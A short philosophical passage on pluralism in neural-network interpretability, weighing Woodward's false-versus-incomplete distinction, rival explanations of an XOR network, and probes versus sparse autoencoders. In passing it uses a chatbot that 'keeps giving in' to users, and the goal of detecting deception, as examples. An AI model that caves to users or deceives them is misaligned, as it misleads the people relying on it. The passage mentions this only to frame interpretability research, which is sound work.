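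Woodward's distinction between false claims and incomplete ones offers an answer to the usual complaint that pluralism lets everyone keep their favourite explanation. The purpose of an explanation affects which omissions matter, so an engineer repairing a circuit may need details that a doctor choosing a chatbot can ignore. But if a chatbot keeps giving in after a feature is suppressed, the claim that suppressing that feature would stop it is false whatever the purpose. The thousands of explanations of one XOR network therefore do not support pluralism, because most of them are competing answers to the same question about how that network computes its output.

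Pluralists accept reconciliation as a division of labour in which explanations must be consistent wherever they make claims about the same thing. Pluralism would look much weaker if one way of dividing up networks proved best for predicting and editing behaviour, detecting deception and explaining interactions with users. So far, researchers have needed different tools for different jobs, such as linear probes for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for unknown ones. This fits pluralism, but it could also mean that current methods are still too crude to find one division that works for every job.
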